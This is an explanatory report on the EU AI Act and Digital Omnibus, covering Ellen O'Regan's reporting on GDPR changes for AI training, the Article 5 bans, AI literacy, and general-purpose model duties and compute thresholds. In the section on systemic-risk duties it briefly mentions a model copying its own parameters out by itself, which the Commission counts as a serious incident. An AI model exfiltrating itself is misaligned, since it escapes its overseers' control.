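# Ellen O'Regan's reporting and the enforcement of the EU AI Act: the AI Office, its deadlines and its guidance

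## Ellen O'Regan's reporting and the law it concerns

Ellen O'Regan is a journalist at Politico, which covers European Union politics from Brussels. Her only confirmed article on the EU's AI policy is *Brussels knifes privacy to feed the AI boom*, published on 10 November 2025. No article about the EU's AI Office is confirmed as hers, so the later sections rely on official documents and other outlets.

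Her article dealt with leaked drafts of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission, the EU's executive, formally proposed nine days later. The package covers both the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how information about people may be used. The Commission has since obtained later deadlines for parts of the AI Act, but the GDPR, which was O'Regan's subject, has not changed so far.

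### The AI Act and its calendar

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, ties a company's duties to the risk of what its AI does. It bans a few practices as too risky. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, are allowed under strict conditions. The provider of such a system (whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name) has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and make sure that a human can oversee it. Deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work, have lighter duties. For lower-risk systems, the Act mainly requires openness, such as making sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot and labelling deepfakes. Spam filters and the AI in video games face almost no duties.

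The Act classifies AI by use, which is hard to do for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because the same model can write a poem or screen a job applicant. Providers of these models therefore have separate duties. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supports the Act's implementation and supervises these models.

The AI Act entered into force, meaning it became law, on 1 August 2024, but nobody had to do anything on that day. Each group of rules has a later application date, from which people must follow it. The gap gives companies time to prepare and governments time to set up authorities. It also lets legislators reconsider a rule and postpone it before anyone has had to comply, as they did with the rules for high-risk systems.

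| Date | What happens under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans and a duty to ensure staff understand AI ("AI literacy") begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of GPAI providers begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | General application date for most remaining rules; the Commission can now fine GPAI providers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
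| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and toys (originally 2 August 2027) |

The last two rows show changes made by the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament adopted the AI part of the package in June 2026, and it has been in force since July, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus*. That is quick for EU legislation, probably because the first high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply on 2 August.

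Besides moving dates, the amendments simplified the obligations of smaller organisations and widened the restrictions on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a summary by the public policy professor Philip Haynes.

Few people seem happy with the result. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found that industry complained the wider deregulation drive was too slow, while digital-rights groups complained it went too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels to buy time. She has a point about the high-risk rules, because a later date gives companies that found the duties unworkable in 2026 longer to prepare but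 doesn't make the duties easier.

### What O'Regan reported in November 2025

Part of the package concerns the GDPR, which requires anyone who processes personal data in the EU to have a legal ground for doing so. Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person. Consent is the best-known ground. Another is "legitimate interest", which allows a company to process data without consent if it has a genuine interest, it needs the data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Processing especially sensitive information, such as a person's health, religion, ethnicity or political views, is forbidden unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

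AI developers have trouble with both rules. They train models on enormous collections of text and images, much of it from the open web, and they cannot ask everyone who appears there for permission or reliably find every mention of someone's illness. O'Regan listed the consequences so far. Meta, X and LinkedIn had delayed AI products in Europe after the Irish data protection authority intervened. Google had to pause its Bard chatbot and faced an inquiry by the same authority, and Italy's regulator had temporarily blocked ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

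Politico had obtained draft documents showing how the Commission meant to respond. eDiscovery Today's *European Union Officials Ready to Sacrifice Privacy Rules for AI*, a blog post that credits O'Regan and relays her findings at length, sets out the main changes:

- New exceptions would allow AI companies to process sensitive data in order to train and run their systems.
- The Commission would also redraw the definition of sensitive data, so that the extra protection no longer covered everything it covers now.
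- Pseudonymised data, from which someone has removed or masked the identifying details, might no longer always count as personal data. The GDPR would then not apply to it at all.
- Website and app owners would gain legal grounds for tracking users other than consent.

The Commission said it was only making "targeted" amendments and trimming excess. O'Regan reported "far-reaching changes" for the benefit of AI developers. Her description fits the list better, mostly because of the third item, the change to the definition of personal data. That definition determines what the whole regulation covers, so changing it affects much more than AI or paperwork. In the Commission's defence, the draft reflected a recent ruling on pseudonymised data by the EU's top court. Whether the draft went further than the ruling became one of the main disputes of the following year.

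O'Regan also had documents showing where governments stood on rewriting the GDPR. Estonia, France, Austria and Slovenia firmly opposed any rewrite. Germany, usually known for strictness on privacy, was pushing for big changes to help AI.

O'Regan quoted critics of the plan, including Jan Philipp Albrecht, a former member of the European Parliament and one of the GDPR's chief architects, who said that the Commission was "undermining European standards dramatically". Max Schrems, whose court cases brought down two major arrangements for sending European data to the United States, objected to the procedure as much as the content and accused the Commission of trying to overrun everyone else in Brussels in secret. The Czech Green lawmaker Markéta Gregorová said that fundamental rights must outweigh financial interests. Aura Salla, a Finnish centre-right lawmaker who used to run Meta's lobbying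 office in Brussels, was more supportive. She said she would welcome the proposal "if done correctly", because it could give AI companies legal certainty.

The Brussels economics think tank Bruegel also had doubts about the ideas. Before the formal proposal, it urged legislators to reject them if they survived. One would have let a company refuse a person's request to see their own data if the person wanted it for something other than data protection. Bruegel said a worker in a legal dispute with an employer could lose out. It granted that fairness and privacy cost money. Removing gender bias from prediction models in e-commerce, for example, raises costs by 8 to 10%. But privacy protection also increases consumers' trust, and Bruegel thought the economic return from weakening it was unclear.

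### How the drafts compare with the proposal

The Commission presented the package on 19 November 2025. DW's *EU plans to ease GDPR laws and AI constraints in major shift* (2025), published the day before, traced a leaked Commission document to the German site netzpolitik.org, so O'Regan's account for Politico did not depend on documents that only Politico had.

Most of what she described was in the formal proposal. The Commission proposed to change the definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes an amendment under which data would not necessarily count as personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. The Commission also proposed a new Article 88c, which would confirm legitimate interest as a ground for using personal data in AI. The proposal also included the exceptions for sensitive data. Alexandersson's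 *EU:s nya dataskyddsregler* (2026) summarises the objections of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-society groups. One objection is that such data could stay in AI datasets, even though it would normally have especially strong protection.

The redrawn definition of sensitive data is harder to trace. Later accounts of the negotiations describe exceptions for sensitive data but don't mention a change to the definition, which suggests that the idea was dropped early.

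On cookies, the proposal would have let users set their tracking preferences once, for instance in their browser, and required websites to respect the choice and stop asking for at least six months. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, calls this the only point in the package that civil society received well.

The reactions O'Regan had predicted came quickly. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission accused of massive rollback of digital protections* collected some of them. EDRi called the plans "a major rollback of EU digital protections". The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, welcomed them but wanted a review of the entire digital rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology policy, denied that Brussels was giving in to US pressure and said the aim was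 to support European start-ups and smaller firms.

### The member states rewrite the GDPR changes

Both the Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states sit, must agree to the package before it becomes law. The governments objected first to the GDPR part, and from February 2026 they opposed its new definition of personal data. The EU's two data protection bodies backed them in a joint opinion, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

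By spring the governments had gone further. Stieffatre (2026), writing for the news agency Agence Europe about a compromise text of 15 April, reported that they explicitly opposed Article 88c, the clause on AI training. Their position was stricter than that of the data protection bodies, which had been willing to accept the clause with safeguards. Anyone checking O'Regan's article at that point would have concluded that the Commission had tried to give AI developers a great deal and that the governments were about to stop it.

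A draft of 2 October from Ireland, which chaired the Council's work in the second half of 2026, restored the clause letting companies rely on legitimate interest, rather than consent, for AI training if they met certain standards. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that several countries still objected. Spain wanted companies to continue to justify any use of real people's data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia complained that the GDPR had always avoided rules for particular technologies, because such rules need updating with every new invention. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark pushed for looser rules, and Germany pushed hardest. About a week earlier, Germany had delayed a vote to propose exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR altogether. Observers thought the plan unrealistic, and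 even some of Germany's allies did not support it.

The governments settled their position on 21 October 2026, the date of the announcement in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It is a mixed answer to the plans O'Regan had described:

- The definition of personal data stays as it is. There are new rules on pseudonymisation, though, and the draft of 2 October still allowed pseudonymised data to count as non-personal in the hands of certain recipients.
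- Companies may use personal data to develop and run AI on the ground of legitimate interest. The clause is now Article 88 bis and refers to people's existing right to object.
- Sensitive data may go into AI training, with safeguards.
- The browser setting for cookies is gone, after opposition from Germany and France among others. In its place comes a longer list of purposes for which a website needs no consent, such as measuring its audience or keeping a user's device secure.

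Commentators disagree about how much the AI clause would change. Cornelißen says AI providers often rely on legitimate interest already, though the legal basis for this is contested, and that the new article would put the practice into law. Schrems sees a much bigger change. In noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy group he founded, he calls the text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the clause presumes a company's interest prevails, even over people who were never its customers and for things they typed into a chat decades ago. It also says the safeguards in the text only repeat duties that already apply.

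The disagreement is about the last step of the legitimate-interest test, which weighs the company's interest against the rights of the people whose data is used. If courts and regulators still weigh these case by case, the clause mostly removes a doubt about whether AI training can qualify at all. If they decide that the clause has already settled the balance, noyb is close to right. Rudl reports that the legal basis is still the GDPR's ordinary article on legitimate interest, which favours the milder reading, but he also calls that basis shaky.

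The sources also conflict on the vote. noyb writes that the text passed with Germany's support, but Rudl reports that Germany voted against it, together with Austria and Estonia. Rudl's account is more specific and gives some of Germany's reasons. Germany had wanted the effects assessed beforehand, and it disliked a rule that would stop websites from repeating a cookie request for four months, when it thought three would be enough. Germany may well have favoured the AI clause and still rejected the package as a whole.

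A year before the vote, O'Regan listed Austria, Estonia, France and Slovenia as the governments opposed to any rewrite. Of the four, only Austria and Estonia still voted no. Germany, the most vocal supporter of change in her article, also voted no, but for quite different reasons.

### Where the changes stand now

The Parliament has yet to agree on a position, and its two lead negotiators want nearly opposite things. Salla, who cautiously welcomed the leaked plans in O'Regan's article, now calls for a real deregulation agenda and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, says she will not compromise on data protection and doubts that eroding it would make Europe more competitive. According to Ströbele Romero, the two were working through more than 1,500 amendments from their colleagues in early October.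 Alexandersson put the number at 1,840 in November. Some amendments would strengthen people's rights, while others would weaken them further.

The Commission stands by its text. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for justice and consumer protection, told a conference of privacy professionals in Brussels in November that simplification "does not mean deregulation". He said that the GDPR proposals drew on court rulings and the opinions of the data protection authorities, but those authorities have objected to the new definition of personal data.

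*McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) reported on 23 November that the three-way talks between Parliament, Council and Commission had not begun, and they cannot begin until the Parliament has its position. The usual target for that is February 2027, and McGrath hoped for the first quarter of that year. Kai Zenner, who advises the German lawmaker Axel Voss on digital policy, said at the same conference as McGrath that he expects the Parliament to need longer.

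## The February 2025 bans and the AI literacy duty

The bans and the AI literacy duty were the first parts of the AI Act that companies had to follow, starting on 2 February 2025. The Act's definitions began to apply the same day, including the definition of an "AI system", which determines whether the law covers a piece of software.

### The eight banned practices

The bans are in Article 5. Most of the examples below come from *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The exceptions follow the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

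| Banned practice | Example | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation or deception | A chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves | Lawful persuasion, such as openly personalised advertising |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | A toy that talks children into dangerous challenges | Applies only if significant harm is reasonably likely |
| Social scoring | A welfare agency that rates families' risk of fraud by their ethnic origin | Legitimate scoring, including some credit scores |
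| Predicting crime from a person's profile or personality alone | Police software that picks out future rioters by their facial features | Software that supports a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Untargeted scraping of faces | Copying billions of photos from social media into a face recognition database | Searches for particular people |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | A call centre that tracks its employees' anger | Medical and safety uses |
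| Sorting people by sensitive traits using biometric data | A social network that guesses users' sexual orientation from photos to choose their adverts | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Police cameras that look for wanted people in a shopping centre | Searches for certain victims, missing people and suspects in serious crimes; specific threats such as terrorist attacks |

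Each ban has several conditions, and a practice is prohibited only if it meets all of them, so the bans can be narrower than they sound. A shopping centre that uses live face recognition for its own purposes to catch shoplifters is not doing police work, so the last ban in the table doesn't cover it, although data protection law still does. If the police ask the centre to do this, the practice becomes illegal, because shoplifting is not among the serious crimes in the exception.

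### The literacy duty

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The duty also covered other people who operated AI on a company's behalf, such as contractors.

The Act required no exam, certificate or set number of training hours. How much staff had to know depended on what they already knew, what the system was for and whom it affected. A recruiter who ranks applicants with AI, for example, would need to know that the ranking can be biased and when to overrule it. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails would need to know much less. This flexibility was sensible, but it meant no company could be certain it had done enough.

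In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. Parliament and the governments kept it in a weaker form. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 2026, companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every company and particularly burdened smaller ones. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

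A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new version as an obligation of means. A company has to make an effort, but it doesn't break the law just because an employee still misunderstands the software. The change is probably smaller than it looks, since the old wording already required only what companies could reasonably do. A company that does nothing is in breach under either version.

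### Rules first, guidance later

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on them. Agence Europe's *First rules of AI Act come into force* (2025) called the Commission slow and noted that the guidelines should have coincided with the rules. The Commission published the guidelines on 4 February.

The two-day delay mattered because companies had to comply by the Sunday, and any whose product might be banned needed time to change or withdraw it. They had spent the six-month preparation period without the Commission's interpretation of the bans.

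Employers could see from the text of the Act that inferring workers' emotions was illegal except for medical or safety reasons. It was less clear whether job applicants counted as workers, or whether the ban covered software that judges the mood of an email. Even *As of February 2025* (2025), an explainer by AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, wrongly gives tiredness as an example of an emotional state covered by the ban. The Act's preamble excludes fatigue because it is a physical state.

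The guidelines of 4 February settled many such questions provisionally, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. They run to well over 100 pages and have been available in all the EU's official languages only since 29 July 2025. Separate guidelines on what counts as an AI system also came out in February, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Until then, a company that sold fairly simple statistical software had no official help deciding whether the bans applied to it.

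For the next six months, companies knew roughly what the rules meant but often not who would enforce them. Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the responsible authorities, and the provisions on fines did not apply until that day. The European Commission insisted that the bans were fully binding in the meantime. Anyone affected could ask a national court for an interim injunction, an order to stop the practice while the case was pending. To use this remedy, an employee would have to find out about the software, hire a lawyer and sue their own employer.

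Enforcement by public authorities took longer still, and many countries were late in setting up those authorities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates the start of enforcement by the AI Office and national authorities to 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the bans took effect.

The Commission essentially responded to complaints about timing by saying that companies had to obey the law with or without guidelines. It had consulted companies, campaigners, academics, governments and the Parliament on the text, which probably explains some of the delay. It also described the guidelines as a first interpretation that it would revise with experience. Delays to standards and guidance were later among the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, but nobody postponed the bans. This difference seems defensible,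 because most companies don't do anything close to a banned practice, whereas the high-risk rules require a lot of paperwork from ordinary businesses.

### Emotion recognition in a call centre

Suppose a call centre buys software that listens to its agents and reports when they sound angry. The Commission's guidelines set four conditions for the ban:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system. This covers both the software company and the call centre.
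2. The system infers emotions from biometric data, which means measurements of a person's body or behaviour. Voices, facial expressions and typing rhythm all qualify.
3. It does so at work or in education.
4. It has no medical or safety purpose.

The software meets all four, so it is illegal. The ban would not apply if the call centre monitored only its customers' voices. It also does not apply to software that analyses the wording of agents' emails, because text is not biometric data. Using the voice software on job applicants is illegal, since the Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace.

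The Commission also allows emotion recognition for staff training, as long as the human resources department never sees the results and they cannot affect anyone's promotion. This is more generous than Article 5 itself, which makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so a court might not accept it.

The Commission reads the two written exceptions strictly. A company may use the technology to help an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions, but not to monitor stress for a general wellbeing programme or to detect burnout or depression. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't count. An employer could measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but only if no less intrusive method would work, and it could not reuse the data to judge that person's performance. Software that warns a driver who is getting tired doesn't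 need an exception, because it doesn't infer an emotion.

An agent who objected to the software, or anyone else with grounds to suspect a breach, could complain to the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems on the market follow the rules. The authority could also act without a complaint. If the case affected other countries, the authority would have to inform their authorities and the Commission, which can decide whether the system is illegal.

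The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

### Criticism of the exceptions

Most systems that escape a ban through an exception count as high-risk, and so does emotion recognition outside work and education. The call centre that monitors its customers will therefore face strict duties instead of a ban, but only from December 2027, when the high-risk rules for such systems now start. Until then, it mainly has to follow transparency rules and data protection law.

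AlgorithmWatch is most concerned about the police and security services. The Act does not cover AI used solely for national security, an exemption the group says hardline governments lobbied for. Police are also exempt from part of the ban on sorting people by sensitive traits. The Act restricts live face recognition but does not ban running the same software on recorded footage. AlgorithmWatch says suspicion of any crime is enough to justify that.

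The European Commission responds to such concerns by pointing to safeguards in the AI Act and other laws. Before police use live identification, they need a national law that permits it, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and, as a rule, approval from a court or independent authority. Police data protection law allows biometric searches of recorded footage only where strictly necessary, and the Commission doubts that identifying a demonstrator afterwards would pass that test. These safeguards depend heavily on how strictly national courts and authorities interpret words like "necessary".

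AlgorithmWatch also objects that European companies can still export systems banned in the EU. This objection is hard to answer, because if a system is incompatible with human rights in the EU, it is not obvious why a company there should be free to sell it to a government elsewhere.

### The ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI that produces realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The best-known targets are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. Legislators agreed on the change after an international outcry over such images made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The Parliament approved it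 as part of the wider amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

An app built to make such material is illegal. General image generators are harder to judge because almost any capable one could produce it. Under the European Parliament and Council's text, a provider breaks the law if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get this material without significant technical changes. Safeguards can include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They should match the state of the art and demonstrably work, but they don't have to be perfect. The ban on intimate images doesn't apply to cartoons and pictures that leave intimate parts covered. The ban on child abuse material allows for police investigations and safety testing.

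Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. The Act counts only professional users as deployers, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home doesn't violate it, although criminal law may well apply. The ban mainly targets the companies that offer the tools. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, described this as "stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

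For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. This broad category includes leftover search results whose content may never have existed. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. More important for the ban, 22 members appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudification app next to a politician's biography or portrait. The researchers want the EU to enforce the ban fully and extend it to these sites and to the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also point out that EU law sets no fixed deadline for taking images down, while the United States and Britain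 now require removal within 48 hours.

Guidance is late again for the new bans. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, more than a month after the bans began to apply, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), an AI-written news item that cites the Commission's consultation page. This time the fines applied from the first day, with the same maximum as for the older bans. A provider of a general image generator therefore has to judge for itself whether its safeguards are adequate, and could be fined €35 million or more if it gets this wrong.

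National authorities are the main enforcers here too. The amendments also give the AI Office sole charge of many AI systems built on their provider's own model, probably including Grok.

### Cases so far

It is unclear whether anyone has brought a case under Article 5. A case could begin with an authority or a court in any of the 27 member states and attract little attention elsewhere. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that some of the AI Office's procedural rules were still a draft in October 2026, so the Office has probably not fined anyone yet.

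## The August 2025 rules and the guidelines on which models they cover

The February 2025 bans cover certain uses of AI. The rules that began to apply on 2 August 2025 place duties on the companies that provide general-purpose AI models. This time the Commission published its guidelines before the rules applied, though only two weeks before.

### What model providers have to do

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as it stood in July 2026, lists four main duties for the provider of a GPAI model:

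- Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand this to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs by authors and publishers.
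- Publish a summary of the training data.

The second duty matters most to other businesses. A company that builds recruitment software on someone else's model can hardly manage its product's risks if it knows nothing about the model. The provider may still protect its trade secrets. Providers must use the AI Office's template for the public summary. The template came out on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

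Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act uses "systemic risk" for dangers, for example to public health or security, that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count it as a serious incident if someone steals a model's parameters or if the model copies them out by itself.

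Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Their providers don't have to retrain them if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they have to disclose and justify any resulting gaps. The European Commission considers a model to be the same model whatever its provider does to it after the main training run. If a company releases a much improved version of an older model in 2026 without a new main training run, it can therefore probably still wait until 2027 to comply.

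### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A developer can't check that with a calculator, so the European Commission added a test with two conditions:

1. The model's training compute, meaning the total arithmetic that went into training it, is greater than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). That is a 1 followed by 23 zeros.
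2. The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

The number is based on the Act's preamble, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, is general enough. The Commission estimated how much compute developers had used for eight models of roughly that size. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's draft had set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it because academics and non-profit groups had trained several of the smaller models in its original sample only for research.

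The second condition excludes models that play chess or forecast the weather, however much compute they use. Language matters because a model that can use it can also communicate, store knowledge and reason.

These two conditions don't settle every case. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both, but the Commission doesn't consider it general-purpose because it does only one narrow job. A model below the threshold can also count if it is unusually versatile. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, objects that "significant generality" remains undefined, which leaves companies uncertain. This criticism is fair for borderline cases, though it is usually obvious whether an ordinary chatbot model counts.

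By July 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10^23 FLOP threshold and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack.

To be covered, a model must also be on the EU market, a condition the European Commission interprets broadly. Offering the model for download, through a chatbot or inside an app is enough, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU can avoid the rules by clearly excluding use in the EU, but anyone who then builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the model's provider.

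Even purely internal use can bring a model under the rules if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is exempt. It is less clear whether the rules apply when an AI company uses an unreleased model only for its own research, because the Act's definition exempts models in research and development before they reach the market.

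### The threshold for systemic risk

The Act itself sets the second threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a hundred times the first. A model that exceeds it is presumed to have the capabilities that create systemic risk.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the Commission expects them to make an estimate before the main training run starts. The AI Office should therefore hear about a powerful model well before the public can use it.

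A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, but it has to supply evidence, such as test results. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers a dangerous capability a risk that someone has to manage, even with good safeguards in place. That seems right, since safeguards can fail or users can remove them. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

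The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### A worked example

Companies can estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. For many language models there is a quicker method, which the European Commission also accepts:

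training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, often a word or part of a word. The formula multiplies by 6 because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token.

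For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The table compares it with a much larger model trained on the same amount of data.

| | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| General-purpose (above 10^23)? | Yes | Yes |
| Presumed systemic risk (above 10^25)? | No | Yes |
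| Someone who modifies the model becomes a provider above | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in such estimates. An error of that size wouldn't change the result for either model, but it could for a model close to a threshold.

The last row concerns companies that train someone else's model further. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Since the number of parameters usually stays the same, a third of the compute means a third of the data, which is another 5 trillion tokens for either model.

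The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the limit today, but expects more to do so as companies spend more on them. A law firm that trains the smaller model on 100 million tokens of its own documents, for example, uses about 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the amount that would make it a provider.

A company that crosses the limit has to document only its changes and the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model, including notifying the Commission.

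If a company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary GPAI model and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for one with systemic risk. Both limits are lower than those in the table, so companies have a reason to ask the original developer for the compute figure.

### The open-source exemption

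Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there, unlike other foreign providers. They all still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing a model reveals little about the data behind it. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so only the smaller model in the example could qualify.

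Many models that people call "open" don't qualify either. Everyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and pass on the model, and the developer must publish its parameters and information about its design and use. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have contained such a user limit.

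The developer can't charge for the model. Offering it only on a website with paid advertisements counts as charging, and asking for personal data in return generally does too. The developer can sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the model itself remains free to use.

The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. One paragraph lets developers require credit and sharing under similar terms, but allows almost no other limits on use. A later one permits proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. The later paragraph probably lets a developer forbid the use of its model for weapons, but the Commission could have made this simpler.

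### Is compute a good test?

The main advantage of compute is that a company can easily work it out before training. A company can only test what a model can do once the model exists, and people can disagree about which tests matter. Compute also combines the model's size and the amount of data in one number. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable option for now, and says it may use benchmarks in future.

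Its own examples show some of the imperfections. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the 10^23 threshold, even though it has well over the billion parameters that the Act's preamble mentions. Another with only 600 million parameters exceeds the threshold because its developer used about eleven times as much data.

A more serious problem is that a compute threshold can miss capable models. Better training methods achieve the same results with less compute. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, and the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. Developers must count the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, but this may be far less. The threshold also doesn't cover the extra compute that some models use each time they answer a difficult question.

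The 10^25 threshold can also cover too many models. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones of the day, so the standard rises as they improve, but the threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. As a result, more and more models will pass 10^25 without being close to the most advanced.

Compute still works reasonably well as a first filter because the Commission can correct errors in both directions. When an ordinary model exceeds the threshold, the error is easier to fix because the provider has a strong reason to contest the classification. If a dangerous model stays below the threshold, its provider doesn't have to report it, so the Commission or its scientific advisers have to notice it themselves.

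The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold without a full new law, but the threshold was still in the law in July 2026, as the Commission's *Article 51* shows. The Commission doesn't appear to have revised the guidelines either. The AI Office has added a list of answers to common questions, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

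### The Code of Practice

Companies can use the guidelines to check whether the rules apply to them, and the voluntary Code of Practice to see how to comply. The Code was due under the Act by 2 May 2025. It appeared about ten weeks late, on 10 July, just over three weeks before companies' duties began.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

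Signing the code has practical benefits. The European Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to it, and may take their commitments into account when it sets fines. Companies that don't sign have to explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the code, and can expect more requests for information.

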